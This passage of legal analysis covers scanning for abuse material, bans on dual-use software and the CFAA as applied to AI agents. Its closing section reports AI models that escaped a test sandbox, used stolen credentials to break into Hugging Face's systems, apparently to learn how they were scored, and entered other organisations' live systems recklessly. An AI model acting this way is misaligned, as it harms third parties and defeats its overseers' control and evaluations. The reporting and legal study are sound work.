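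A court may suppress evidence that police find after viewing reported material without a warrant. In *Braun*, a state agent viewed the two reported images without one and used his description of them to get a warrant to search Braun's home, where officers found discs on which Braun had allegedly recorded his online contacts with girls. The judge suppressed the evidence in the federal production case, though Braun had already been sentenced to three years in state prison for possession. Johnson's conviction survived a similar objection because the detective later asked a magistrate for a warrant and relied in good faith on the magistrate's mistaken or at least debatable answer that he did not need one.

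Perceptual hashing also has less legal support than exact matching, although it is better at finding altered copies. Google's video tool counts slightly altered copies and clips mixed with other footage as matches, and in *Johnson* the D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match.

The government could also rely on *Blocker*, in which the Seventh Circuit held that a user who accepts terms allowing Dropbox to inspect files has consented to the search, even if he never read them. The Second and Fourth Circuits have rejected this reasoning for similar terms. If the Seventh Circuit's view prevailed, a scanning mandate might be easier to defend, although it would be odd to call consent voluntary if the law required every provider to demand it. The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conducted a search when they acquired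 a user's location data from Google, so people do not always lose their privacy in data they hand to a company. The justices had not yet decided whether to take up hash matching itself in *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026), but had scheduled the petition for discussion on 28 September.

### Scanning private messages in the European Union

In the EU, a messaging service needs legal permission even to scan messages voluntarily, because privacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages against companies as well as governments. A temporary exception provided this permission until it lapsed in April 2026. Member states and the European Parliament revived it in July, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported. It now runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according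 to PCWPlus' *Az EU meghosszabbította a vitatott „chatellenőrzési” szabályozást*.

The permanent regulation, which critics call "chat control", is still under negotiation after more than four years. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the central dispute as whether services may choose to scan all users, as the Council of member states prefers, or must scan only users under suspicion, as Parliament prefers. A sixth round of talks ended on 29 September 2026 without agreement on private chats, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Companies are therefore still relying on the temporary permission in December 2026. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent opponent of the plan, welcomed the failure of the talks in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*. He regards the voluntary version as mass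 surveillance too.

End-to-end encryption makes the choice harder because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, which leaves the company in between with nothing it can usefully hash. To scan such messages, software on the phone would have to check each picture before encrypting it. Supporters say this leaves the encryption intact, reveals only suspected matches, and may be the only way to find abuse material on services that cannot read their users' messages. Opponents answer that a message is not private if the phone inspects it first, and that a government could later add political material to the list. Users cannot check the list because it has to stay secret.

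Both sides have a point about the technology, but the expansion that opponents worry about would be hard to prevent with a technical safeguard, because the same matching software works on any picture. Scanning on the phone would also bring enforcement back to the user's machine, using a program much like those Doctorow warned about, which work against the computer's owner.

### Reporting duties for cloud and AI companies

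Section 2258A is a workable model for requiring companies to report what they already know. A legislature could require AI companies to report serious misuse they discover, without requiring them to read every conversation, and the Fourth Amendment problem would be small. It would be even smaller for reports about a company's own systems, such as the theft of model weights, because these reports do not require searching anyone's private files.

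The model works less well where illegal material is hard to identify. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal for almost anyone to possess, and one reviewer's decision about an image can be applied to millions of later copies. A request for help finding software flaws could serve either defense or attack, and there is no list of known bad requests to match it against. Companies would rarely have to report if the duty required actual knowledge of a crime. If suspicion were enough and the fines for not reporting were large, they would probably send the authorities many innocent people's conversations. Experience with the CyberTipline suggests that such a law should also specify the minimum information each report must contain.

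Cloud companies that rent out computing power know even less about what their customers do. They have records of names, payments and hours of use, but an image generator and a weather model can look similar from outside. If people run a model on their own hardware, no provider can report them until they send the results through someone else's service, as Anderegg allegedly did.

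## Bans on software made for a forbidden use

A legislature can create a tool offence, which bans the software itself, rather than wait until an offender's files reach a company's servers. Criminals also use ordinary software, so a ban on every program that could help a criminal would cover web browsers. Legislators have narrowed these bans based on a tool's design, its other uses, how the seller advertises it, or the intent of the person dealing with it.

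### Wiretapping devices and digital locks

Congress passed one of the older bans in 1968 as part of its wiretapping law. Section 2512 of title 18 bans making, possessing, selling, shipping or advertising a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for the "surreptitious interception" of communications. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted intentionally, that the defendant knew or had reason to know the device was designed this way, and that there was a link with interstate commerce or the mail. The maximum sentence is five years. Phone companies, government agencies and their contractors are exempt when they act in the normal course of business.

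The word "surreptitious" narrows the ban considerably. It excludes an ordinary tape recorder, which can record a conversation secretly but is not designed for secrecy. The Senate committee that reported the bill gave a transmitter disguised as a martini olive as an example of a banned device. It added that a device would not escape the ban merely because it might have innocent uses.

Prosecutors have applied section 2512 to software. StealthGenie was a phone app that secretly passed on the calls and messages of whoever carried the phone. According to its business plan, most sales would come from people who suspected their partners of cheating. Its seller, Hammad Akbar, pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid a $500,000 fine. A more careful seller would have advertised the same app to worried parents. The design would still hide the app from the person it monitors, but a jury would find it harder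 to decide what the app is "primarily" useful for. The statute also makes it a separate crime to promote *any* device, even an ordinary recorder, for secret interception.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 has a broader ban. Section 1201 protects digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. No one may make, import, offer to the public or provide a tool, service or component that meets any one of these conditions:

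1. It is primarily designed or produced to get around the lock.
2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from getting around the lock.
3. The supplier markets it for getting around the lock, or knowingly works with someone who does.

Suppose a company sells a program that repairs damaged video files and can also unlock films. If most customers buy it for repairs, the program probably meets neither the design condition nor the use condition. The company still breaks the law if it advertises the program with the words "copy any film you rent".

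A designer's ultimate motive matters little under the condition about design. Defendants in a case about DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, said its developers had wanted to play films on computers running Linux, a free operating system. The trial judge held in 2000 that the program was designed to decrypt the discs, whatever people did with the films afterwards. An appeals court agreed and also rejected a free speech challenge.

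Section 1201 does not punish private possession of a tool, but it separately prohibits breaking an access lock. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular groups of users from that prohibition. These exemptions do not cover supplying tools to others. A researcher with an exemption may therefore be allowed to break a lock even though no company may sell her a program to do it.

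### Hacking tools

British law on hacking tools depends much more on the person's state of mind. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, applies to any "article", including a program or data. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used for a hacking offence. It is also an offence to obtain one intending to use it that way or to supply it for such use. Someone who supplies an article commits an offence even if they only believe that it "is likely to be used" for hacking. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

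None of these offences depends on how a program is designed, so in theory they could cover an ordinary one. The test of likely use worried security professionals most. Suppose that someone publishes a program for testing passwords, and that 2% of the people who download it are criminals. Any one copy is very unlikely to be used in a crime. But if 100 people download it, the chance that at least one is a criminal is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The author can avoid liability if a court looks at each copy separately, but perhaps not if "article" means the program as a whole. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a program is widely used for lawful purposes and sold through legitimate channels, which is helpful but only guidance.

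In practice, cases can be much clearer than this. Goncalo Esteves ran a website where customers could check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware, and he received a two-year sentence in 2018. Security companies offer defenders a very similar check, but Esteves also sold software for disguising malware, which left little doubt about what his customers wanted.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to criminalise producing, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if the person also intends it to be used for one. It also covers possession with that intent. The drafters considered limiting the article to tools made exclusively for crime, but thought exclusive criminal purpose would be too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal might use.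 The article excludes acts without a criminal purpose, such as "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

Countries can opt out of most of the article. When the United States ratified the treaty, it reserved the right not to ban tools designed mainly to damage data or disrupt systems. American prosecutors therefore rely mostly on the law against hacking itself, where the protection for good-faith security research also belongs.

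Germany's experience suggests that unclear wording can discourage security research even without prosecutions. A 2007 amendment banned programs "whose purpose" is to commit certain computer crimes, and some security researchers took their tools offline. Researchers waited until 2009 for the Federal Constitutional Court to give the law a sensible reading. The court explained that a program is not illegal just because it is suitable for crime. Someone must have developed or modified it with criminal use in mind.

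### Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026

Under Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a tool for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. It will also be an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool. The section covers AI models, although it never mentions AI. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The images include realistic ones and "prohibited images" such as drawings. Other sections create similar offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland, though the Scottish one leaves out drawings.

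A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". The last clearly covers a file of model weights, and "service" covers a website that runs the model for customers. The government had in mind offenders who, according to its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, take off-the-shelf image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of one child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

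The accused has to prove any defence. There are five:

- A person charged with possession was sent the generator without asking for it, and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A person charged with possessing, supplying or offering it did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it.
- The person acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
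- The person was a member of one of the intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 or GCHQ) and was carrying out its functions.
- The person worked for or assisted Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work.

The offence has no general defence of having a legitimate reason, unlike the offence of possessing the images themselves. A university researcher who keeps an illegal model to study how its makers trained it would have to show that the work served to prevent or detect crime.

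Internet companies have separate protection. A network that only carries a file for its users commits no offence, nor does a company that keeps an automatic temporary copy to speed up delivery, as long as it follows certain conditions. A company that stores users' files is protected if it did not know that a file was a generator when the user provided it, and promptly removes or blocks it once it finds out. A person who sells a generator loses the defence of ignorance if there was "cause to suspect" what it was, whereas a host is protected until it actually knows. As with the American reporting duty, a company does not have to search.

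If a company commits the offence, a director, manager or similar officer who consented or connived is also guilty, but carelessness is not enough. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Kingsley Napley, explains that section 250 makes a company criminally liable when a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. UK nationals and British companies can also commit the section 72 offence abroad.

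The offence is in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Under the Act's commencement section, section 72 comes into force only on a date that the Secretary of State sets by regulations. The official text still marked it as "prospective" in late August. Only some parts of the Act started on 29 June, including the power to authorise testers and the ban on nudification tools, although Kingsley Napley gave that date for the whole Act. Until section 72 starts, keeping an abuse-image model is not an offence under it, but the images the model produces are already illegal.

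In the factsheet, the government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the section contains no exemption for them. The promise depends on the words "made or adapted for use". Those words should protect the developers of a mainstream image model, who did not make it for abuse images even if someone can use it to produce them. It is less clear how the words apply to a model adapted for adult pornography that also produces pictures of children whenever a user asks. Its maker could say that the adaptation was for adult images. A prosecutor might respond by citing the training data, the maker's messages or the forum where the maker advertised the model.

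A related amendment extends an existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to guides on generating abuse images, which the Internet Watch Foundation had found circulating in 2023. This offence had not come into force by late August either.

### When the safety test is itself a crime

In both Britain and the United States, developers who test an image model by asking it for CSAM commit an offence exactly when the test finds a fault that needs fixing.

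In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the speaker introducing the government's amendment acknowledged that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing". The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) made the stronger claim that existing law stopped developers from running any safety tests, and announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers.

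Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create this scheme by regulations. An authorised tester may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether the technology can create it. The regulations can set conditions and fees, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and create offences for breaking the conditions. The government planned a group of experts to help prevent leaks of illegal images and look after the researchers who have to see them.

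An earlier version of the power covered only CSAM. The new version also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming. According to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the purpose was to protect organisations with "a legitimate need" to test tools, including abuse-image generators. Hanson (2025), the minister who explained the change, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that without such testing, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

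The list of offences the regulations can cover includes making indecent images of children and possessing a generator under section 72, but omits the separate offence of making or supplying a nudification tool. The gap is small, because merely possessing such a tool is not an offence, and ministers can add to the list. A more important limit is that section 111 only empowers ministers to act. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations and authorise a particular tester. The scheme also does not require developers to test. Some campaigners wanted the government to do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

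The United States has no federal scheme of this kind, and as the attorneys general's association noted, federal law has no exception for research. A developer can test indirectly, for example by checking whether a model can produce both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both can probably combine them. But this test is better at measuring what the model has learned than whether its safeguards hold, which is what the developer needs to know. A prosecutor might decide not to charge an honest tester, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that.

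In the section 1201 rulemaking that ended in October 2024, American researchers also sought an exemption for bypassing technical controls on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department had written in support of protecting this kind of research, but the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress did not grant it. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but found too little evidence that section 1201 was impeding it. Researchers had complained largely about companies suspending their accounts for breaking the terms of service, which an exemption would not prevent. The Office also doubted that getting around a chatbot's restrictions with a cleverly worded prompt counted as bypassing a technical control under section 1201.

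The decision was probably right on the evidence, but it left researchers unsure which methods are safe. Even a broad exemption would not have helped with CSAM tests, because it would have affected only section 1201.

### Nudification apps in Britain and the European Union

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Section 99 of the British Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for creating such "purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026. The Home Office published guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026.

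Section 99 differs from section 72 in ways that matter for general-purpose software. It does not cover possession, so it cannot be used against someone who merely has the app on a phone. A tool's purpose is what a reasonable person would think it is in all the circumstances, so a developer cannot avoid liability by calling the app a "swimwear preview". A supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make these images without consent. Consent appears only in this defence, so a company whose app is meant for adults who alter pictures of themselves would have to show that it had taken all reasonable steps to keep out pictures of other people.

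The EU's ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which legislators amended in July. It covers AI systems for making sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or for making child sexual abuse material. Like the Act's other prohibitions, it applies to companies that put a system on the EU market, including those based outside Europe, and to organisations that use one. The Act's duties for users do not apply to people using a system for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law governs cases such as a schoolboy making a fake nude image of a classmate. For prohibited practices, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

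The ban clearly covers systems made only to undress people in pictures. Its application to general image models is less clear, but it matters because users of Grok, the general chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of undressed pictures of women at the start of 2026. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures, and the ban probably covers general systems released without reasonable ones. If regulators read it that way, it works much like the British defence, and developers of general models have to show serious efforts to prevent misuse but not that misuse is impossible.

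### One website, three programs

A website could host a general image model, an add-on that someone trained on abuse images so that the model can produce more of them, and a penetration-testing program, which tries attacks on a computer system to find its weaknesses.

No single statute covers all of these. The American wiretapping law, for instance, does not cover image models. The table therefore compares the wording of the tests as if a legislature had borrowed each one and applied it to abuse images for the model and the add-on, and to break-ins for the penetration-testing program.

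| Borrowed wording | General image model | Abuse-image add-on | Penetration-testing program | Operator of the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Primarily useful" by design (section 2512) | No | Yes | Probably not | Liable for the add-on with reason to know what it is |
| Any of the three conditions in section 1201 | Only if marketed for abuse images | Yes | Only if marketed for break-ins | Liable for the add-on, in a civil case even without knowing |
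| Supplier intends criminal use (section 3A) | Only with that intent | Only with that intent | Only with that intent | Liable only with that intent |
| Supplier believes criminal use likely (section 3A) | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Possibly liable for all three |
| Designed primarily for crime, with criminal intent (Article 6) | No | Yes, with intent | No | Liable for the add-on, with intent |
| "Made or adapted for use" (section 72) | No | Yes | No | Liable for the add-on if it stays up after the operator knows |
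| Reasonable person, with a defence of reasonable steps (section 99) | Probably not, and safeguards are a defence | Yes | Probably not | Liable for the add-on if it stays up after the operator knows |

The add-on is easy to ban under almost any wording, because it has hardly any use besides the forbidden one. Only a pure intent test makes this difficult, since the prosecutor would have to prove what each supplier intended. The wording matters far more for the other two programs. A test of likely use puts their suppliers at legal risk even when almost all their users are honest. That risk grows with the number of users, so publishing a popular program would be riskier than publishing an obscure one, which is hard to justify.

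Tests based on design or adaptation protect general software better, but people can get around them. The maker of the add-on could describe it as a tool for "youthful" adult faces, or split it into two files that each look harmless. A jury may see through this if it has messages or training images to examine. Doing so is harder if only a file of weights remains, because the file shows very little about why anyone made it.

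A ban on adapted tools also becomes weaker as general tools improve. Section 72 is useful because offenders have been training special models to get better abuse images. If a freely available general model could produce the same images from a plain request, offenders would not need an add-on, and the section would not apply. Hacking raises the same problem, because a general AI model that finds security holes for a system's owner can also find them for an intruder. Legislators could respond with a test of likely use, but this would threaten honest developers. Requiring reasonable safeguards, as section 99 in effect does, seems better for a model that runs on a company's own servers, where the company can watch for misuse and correct its mistakes. It works less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can often remove the safeguards, and the developer may already have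 taken every reasonable step.

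## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and access without permission

The CFAA regulates acts, not programs, so people who write ordinary programs avoid the legal risk that some bans on hacking tools create. But prosecutors must show that a person entered a computer without permission and meant to do so, which is harder when software enters the computer.

Congress passed the first version of the act in 1984. Until then prosecutors relied on mail and wire fraud laws, which did not cover everything computer intruders did, according to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of a manual for federal prosecutors. The 1984 law mainly protected national security secrets, financial records and government computers. In 1986 Congress gave it its present name and added offences for fraud, damage and dealing in passwords. Since 1994 victims have also been able to sue.

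### What the statute forbids

The statute, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* in the U.S. Code, applies to "protected computers". These include any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", even one abroad. In practice, that means almost anything connected to the internet. The definition of "computer" excludes little more than typewriters and pocket calculators.

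Congress never defined access "without authorization", but it did define "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to get or change information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Someone who logs in with a stolen password has no authorization. A hospital clerk with a valid login for billing records exceeds her authorization if she gets into a locked folder of psychiatric notes.

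The statute lists seven offences. The most general are in paragraphs (a)(2) and (a)(5):

| Offence | Act | Mental element | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Getting information from a protected computer without authorization or by exceeding it | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit, to further another crime or tort, or for information worth over $5,000 |
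| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a protected computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 1 year, 10 with a listed harm, and up to life if someone dies |
| (a)(5)(B) | Access without authorization that causes damage | Intentional access and reckless damage | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(C) | Access without authorization that causes damage and loss | Intentional access only | 1 year |

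"Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, for example by deleting files or knocking a website offline. The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, interference with someone's medical care, and damage to ten or more computers in a year. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. Paragraph (a)(5)(A) doesn't require access, because an attacker can flood a website with traffic without getting inside.

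Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue for compensation and a court order, but only if the violation involves one of the harms listed in the statute. Companies usually rely on the one that requires at least $5,000 in losses. A firm that spends $3,000 on investigators and $2,500 on restoring its files meets that threshold, since the definition of "loss" includes the cost of responding. The firm must sue within two years. Congress also barred CFAA suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware and software, so a victim cannot use the statute against a company merely for selling a program full of security holes.

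### How the wording spread and courts cut it back

For years the main dispute was whether users committed a crime by breaking a computer owner's written rules. In 2008 federal prosecutors charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped run a fake MySpace profile of a teenage boy. Drew and others used it to befriend and then taunt a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. No law clearly covered this, so prosecutors argued that Drew had broken MySpace's terms of service, which required users to give truthful information, and had therefore used its servers without authorization. A jury convicted her of a misdemeanour under (a)(2). The trial judge threw out the verdict in 2009 because, on that theory, website owners would define what was criminal and anyone who lied about their age or weight could be guilty.

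The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz evaded technical blocks as well as breaking written terms. In 2010 and early 2011 he downloaded millions of articles from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. Visitors were allowed to use the network and read JSTOR articles, but Swartz used an automatic script and changed his laptop's identifying addresses after JSTOR and MIT blocked it. The final indictment had 13 counts, 11 of them under the CFAA, because prosecutors could charge the same downloading under several paragraphs and for several dates. The counts carried a combined maximum of decades in prison, although prosecutors later said they had been ready to recommend six months. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before trial. A bill named after him would have removed breaches of terms of service from the statute, but Congress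 did not pass it.

Courts did more than Congress to narrow the law. David Nosal left an executive search firm and persuaded former colleagues to use their logins to get him confidential client data. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that people do not exceed authorized access by misusing information they are allowed to see. Otherwise an employee who checks sports scores against company policy might commit a federal crime. But in 2016 the same court upheld Nosal's conviction on other counts, because his colleagues had used a current employee's password to get in after the firm cancelled their own access.

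*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the most relevant older case for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Power ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users gave Power their passwords, and Power sent promotional messages through their accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to new ones. The Ninth Circuit held that Power lacked authorization once it had ignored the letter, though breaking the terms of use alone would not have violated the Act. The judges compared Power to a man who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but has been thrown out of the bank for bringing a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't entitle him to go back in.

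The Supreme Court took up the dispute over misuse in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The majority relied heavily on the word "so" in the definition, which they read as covering only information that a person is not entitled to get by using that computer, whatever their reasons.

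This gave courts a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of each area within it. The gate was up for Van Buren, so his motive did not matter. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies do too. That question matters a great deal because website owners can write a rule much more easily than build a barrier.

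In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the test to public web pages. HiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. The court decided, at a preliminary stage, that a page open to everybody probably has no gate, so collecting data from it is probably not access without authorization, even after the owner objects. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. LinkedIn was therefore able to stop hiQ using other laws, despite the Ninth Circuit's ruling on hacking.

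### The Justice Department's policy on security research

Security researchers often have to enter systems in ways the owners have not approved, and section 1030 has no exemption for them. In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith research. Under it, prosecutors should decline a case if the person entered a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, took care to avoid harm, and used what they learned mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors should also not bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms of service, for example by embellishing a dating profile.

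The policy guides only federal prosecutors. Suppose a researcher opens one stranger's record to show that a clinic's booking site leaks patients' details. She can expect federal prosecutors not to charge her, but she can't rely on the policy as a defence if they do. A state prosecutor could still charge her under state law, and the clinic could sue if its response cost at least $5,000. The Department can also withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

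The policy also fits some AI research poorly. A person who tricks a company's chatbot into revealing other customers' data has found a security flaw, but a person who tests whether it gives worse medical advice to women probably hasn't, even if the findings are useful. Most such testers don't need the policy if they only type questions into an account they are allowed to use, but they may need it if the company has banned them and they return under another name.

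### Software that acts for its user: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity AI makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The browser runs on the user's own computer. If a user asks for a phone charger from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for it to follow on the page. If the user is logged in, the Assistant can shop inside their password-protected account.

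Before the browser's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Amazon also tried technical blocks and sent a letter ordering Perplexity to stop. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

These facts resemble those in *Power Ventures*, and the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, treated them that way. On 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). On this view, a user's consent could not override the website's refusal. The Ninth Circuit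 put the order on hold on 17 March, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

At the appeal hearing, the judges were unsure what to compare the Assistant to. According to a report on the investor site Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent.

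On 4 August 2026 the three judges cancelled Chesney's order. They did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the users' consent. They held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers in the first place. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. To access a computer is to enter it. Only the browser, on the user's machine, communicated with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did.
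2. Perplexity did not enter by means of the Assistant either. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person. The user was the person who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.
3. Under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA's words have the same meaning in civil suits, so the rule helped Perplexity too. Amazon's reading might also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

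The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and because the court in that case had assumed access without examining it. Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason as its federal one. The judges also thought Amazon had shown little harm. One of Amazon's complaints was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

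The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, called this conclusion legally and technically right. It does keep a criminal statute from applying to people who use a shopping assistant. But the fact that the Assistant is not a person doesn't settle whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers, because a person can gain access by using a tool. The CFAA's definition of "person" includes companies, so Perplexity could have been the one using the tool. The deciding fact was that the user's computer stood between Perplexity and Amazon. If a competitor ran the same browser in its own data centre, its servers would contact Amazon directly and *Power Ventures* might apply, although shoppers would hardly notice a difference. Cooley and Ropes & Gray warn developers about such designs.

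The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left several questions open. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists among the open questions whether Perplexity lacked authorization, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, and how much control over an agent a developer must have to count as the one gaining access. Contract and tort claims also remain possible. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where the ruling leaves users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. After *Van Buren*, users who log into their own accounts have a strong defense against a hacking claim, but they may still be breaking a contract.

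Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, as Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court. Amazon would normally have until 9 December to ask the Supreme Court to review the August decision.

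### Software that breaks in without instructions

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a user had at least asked the Assistant to visit Amazon. In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, but the sandbox had one link to the outside through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they got into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days.

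Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the models were its own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and found that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted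 evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

If a human employee had done any of this on purpose, it would be an ordinary hacking case. Applying the CFAA to the developer is easy at first. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the elements look roughly like this:

1. A person. A model cannot be a defendant, but a company can.
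2. Access. This is easier to prove than in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. OpenAI was running the models for its own purposes, and no customer's browser stood in between.
3. Lack of authorization. Hugging Face had not invited anyone, and the models used stolen credentials, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports. The gate was clearly down.
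4. A protected computer. The servers of an internet company qualify.
5. Information, damage and loss. Obtaining information is enough for (a)(2). Paragraph (a)(5) requires damage, and copying a file may not impair anything, so the result depends on what the models changed. Investigating 17,000 actions would almost certainly cost more than $5,000.
6. Intent. The person must have accessed the computer intentionally.

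The case against a developer would probably fail on intent. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2), largely to protect people who enter someone else's system by mistake. OpenAI's staff wanted the models to break into targets inside the test, where OpenAI could give permission. There is no public evidence that anyone at the company wanted to enter Hugging Face. The models may have had something like a goal of getting in, but no court has held that a company has the intentions of its software.

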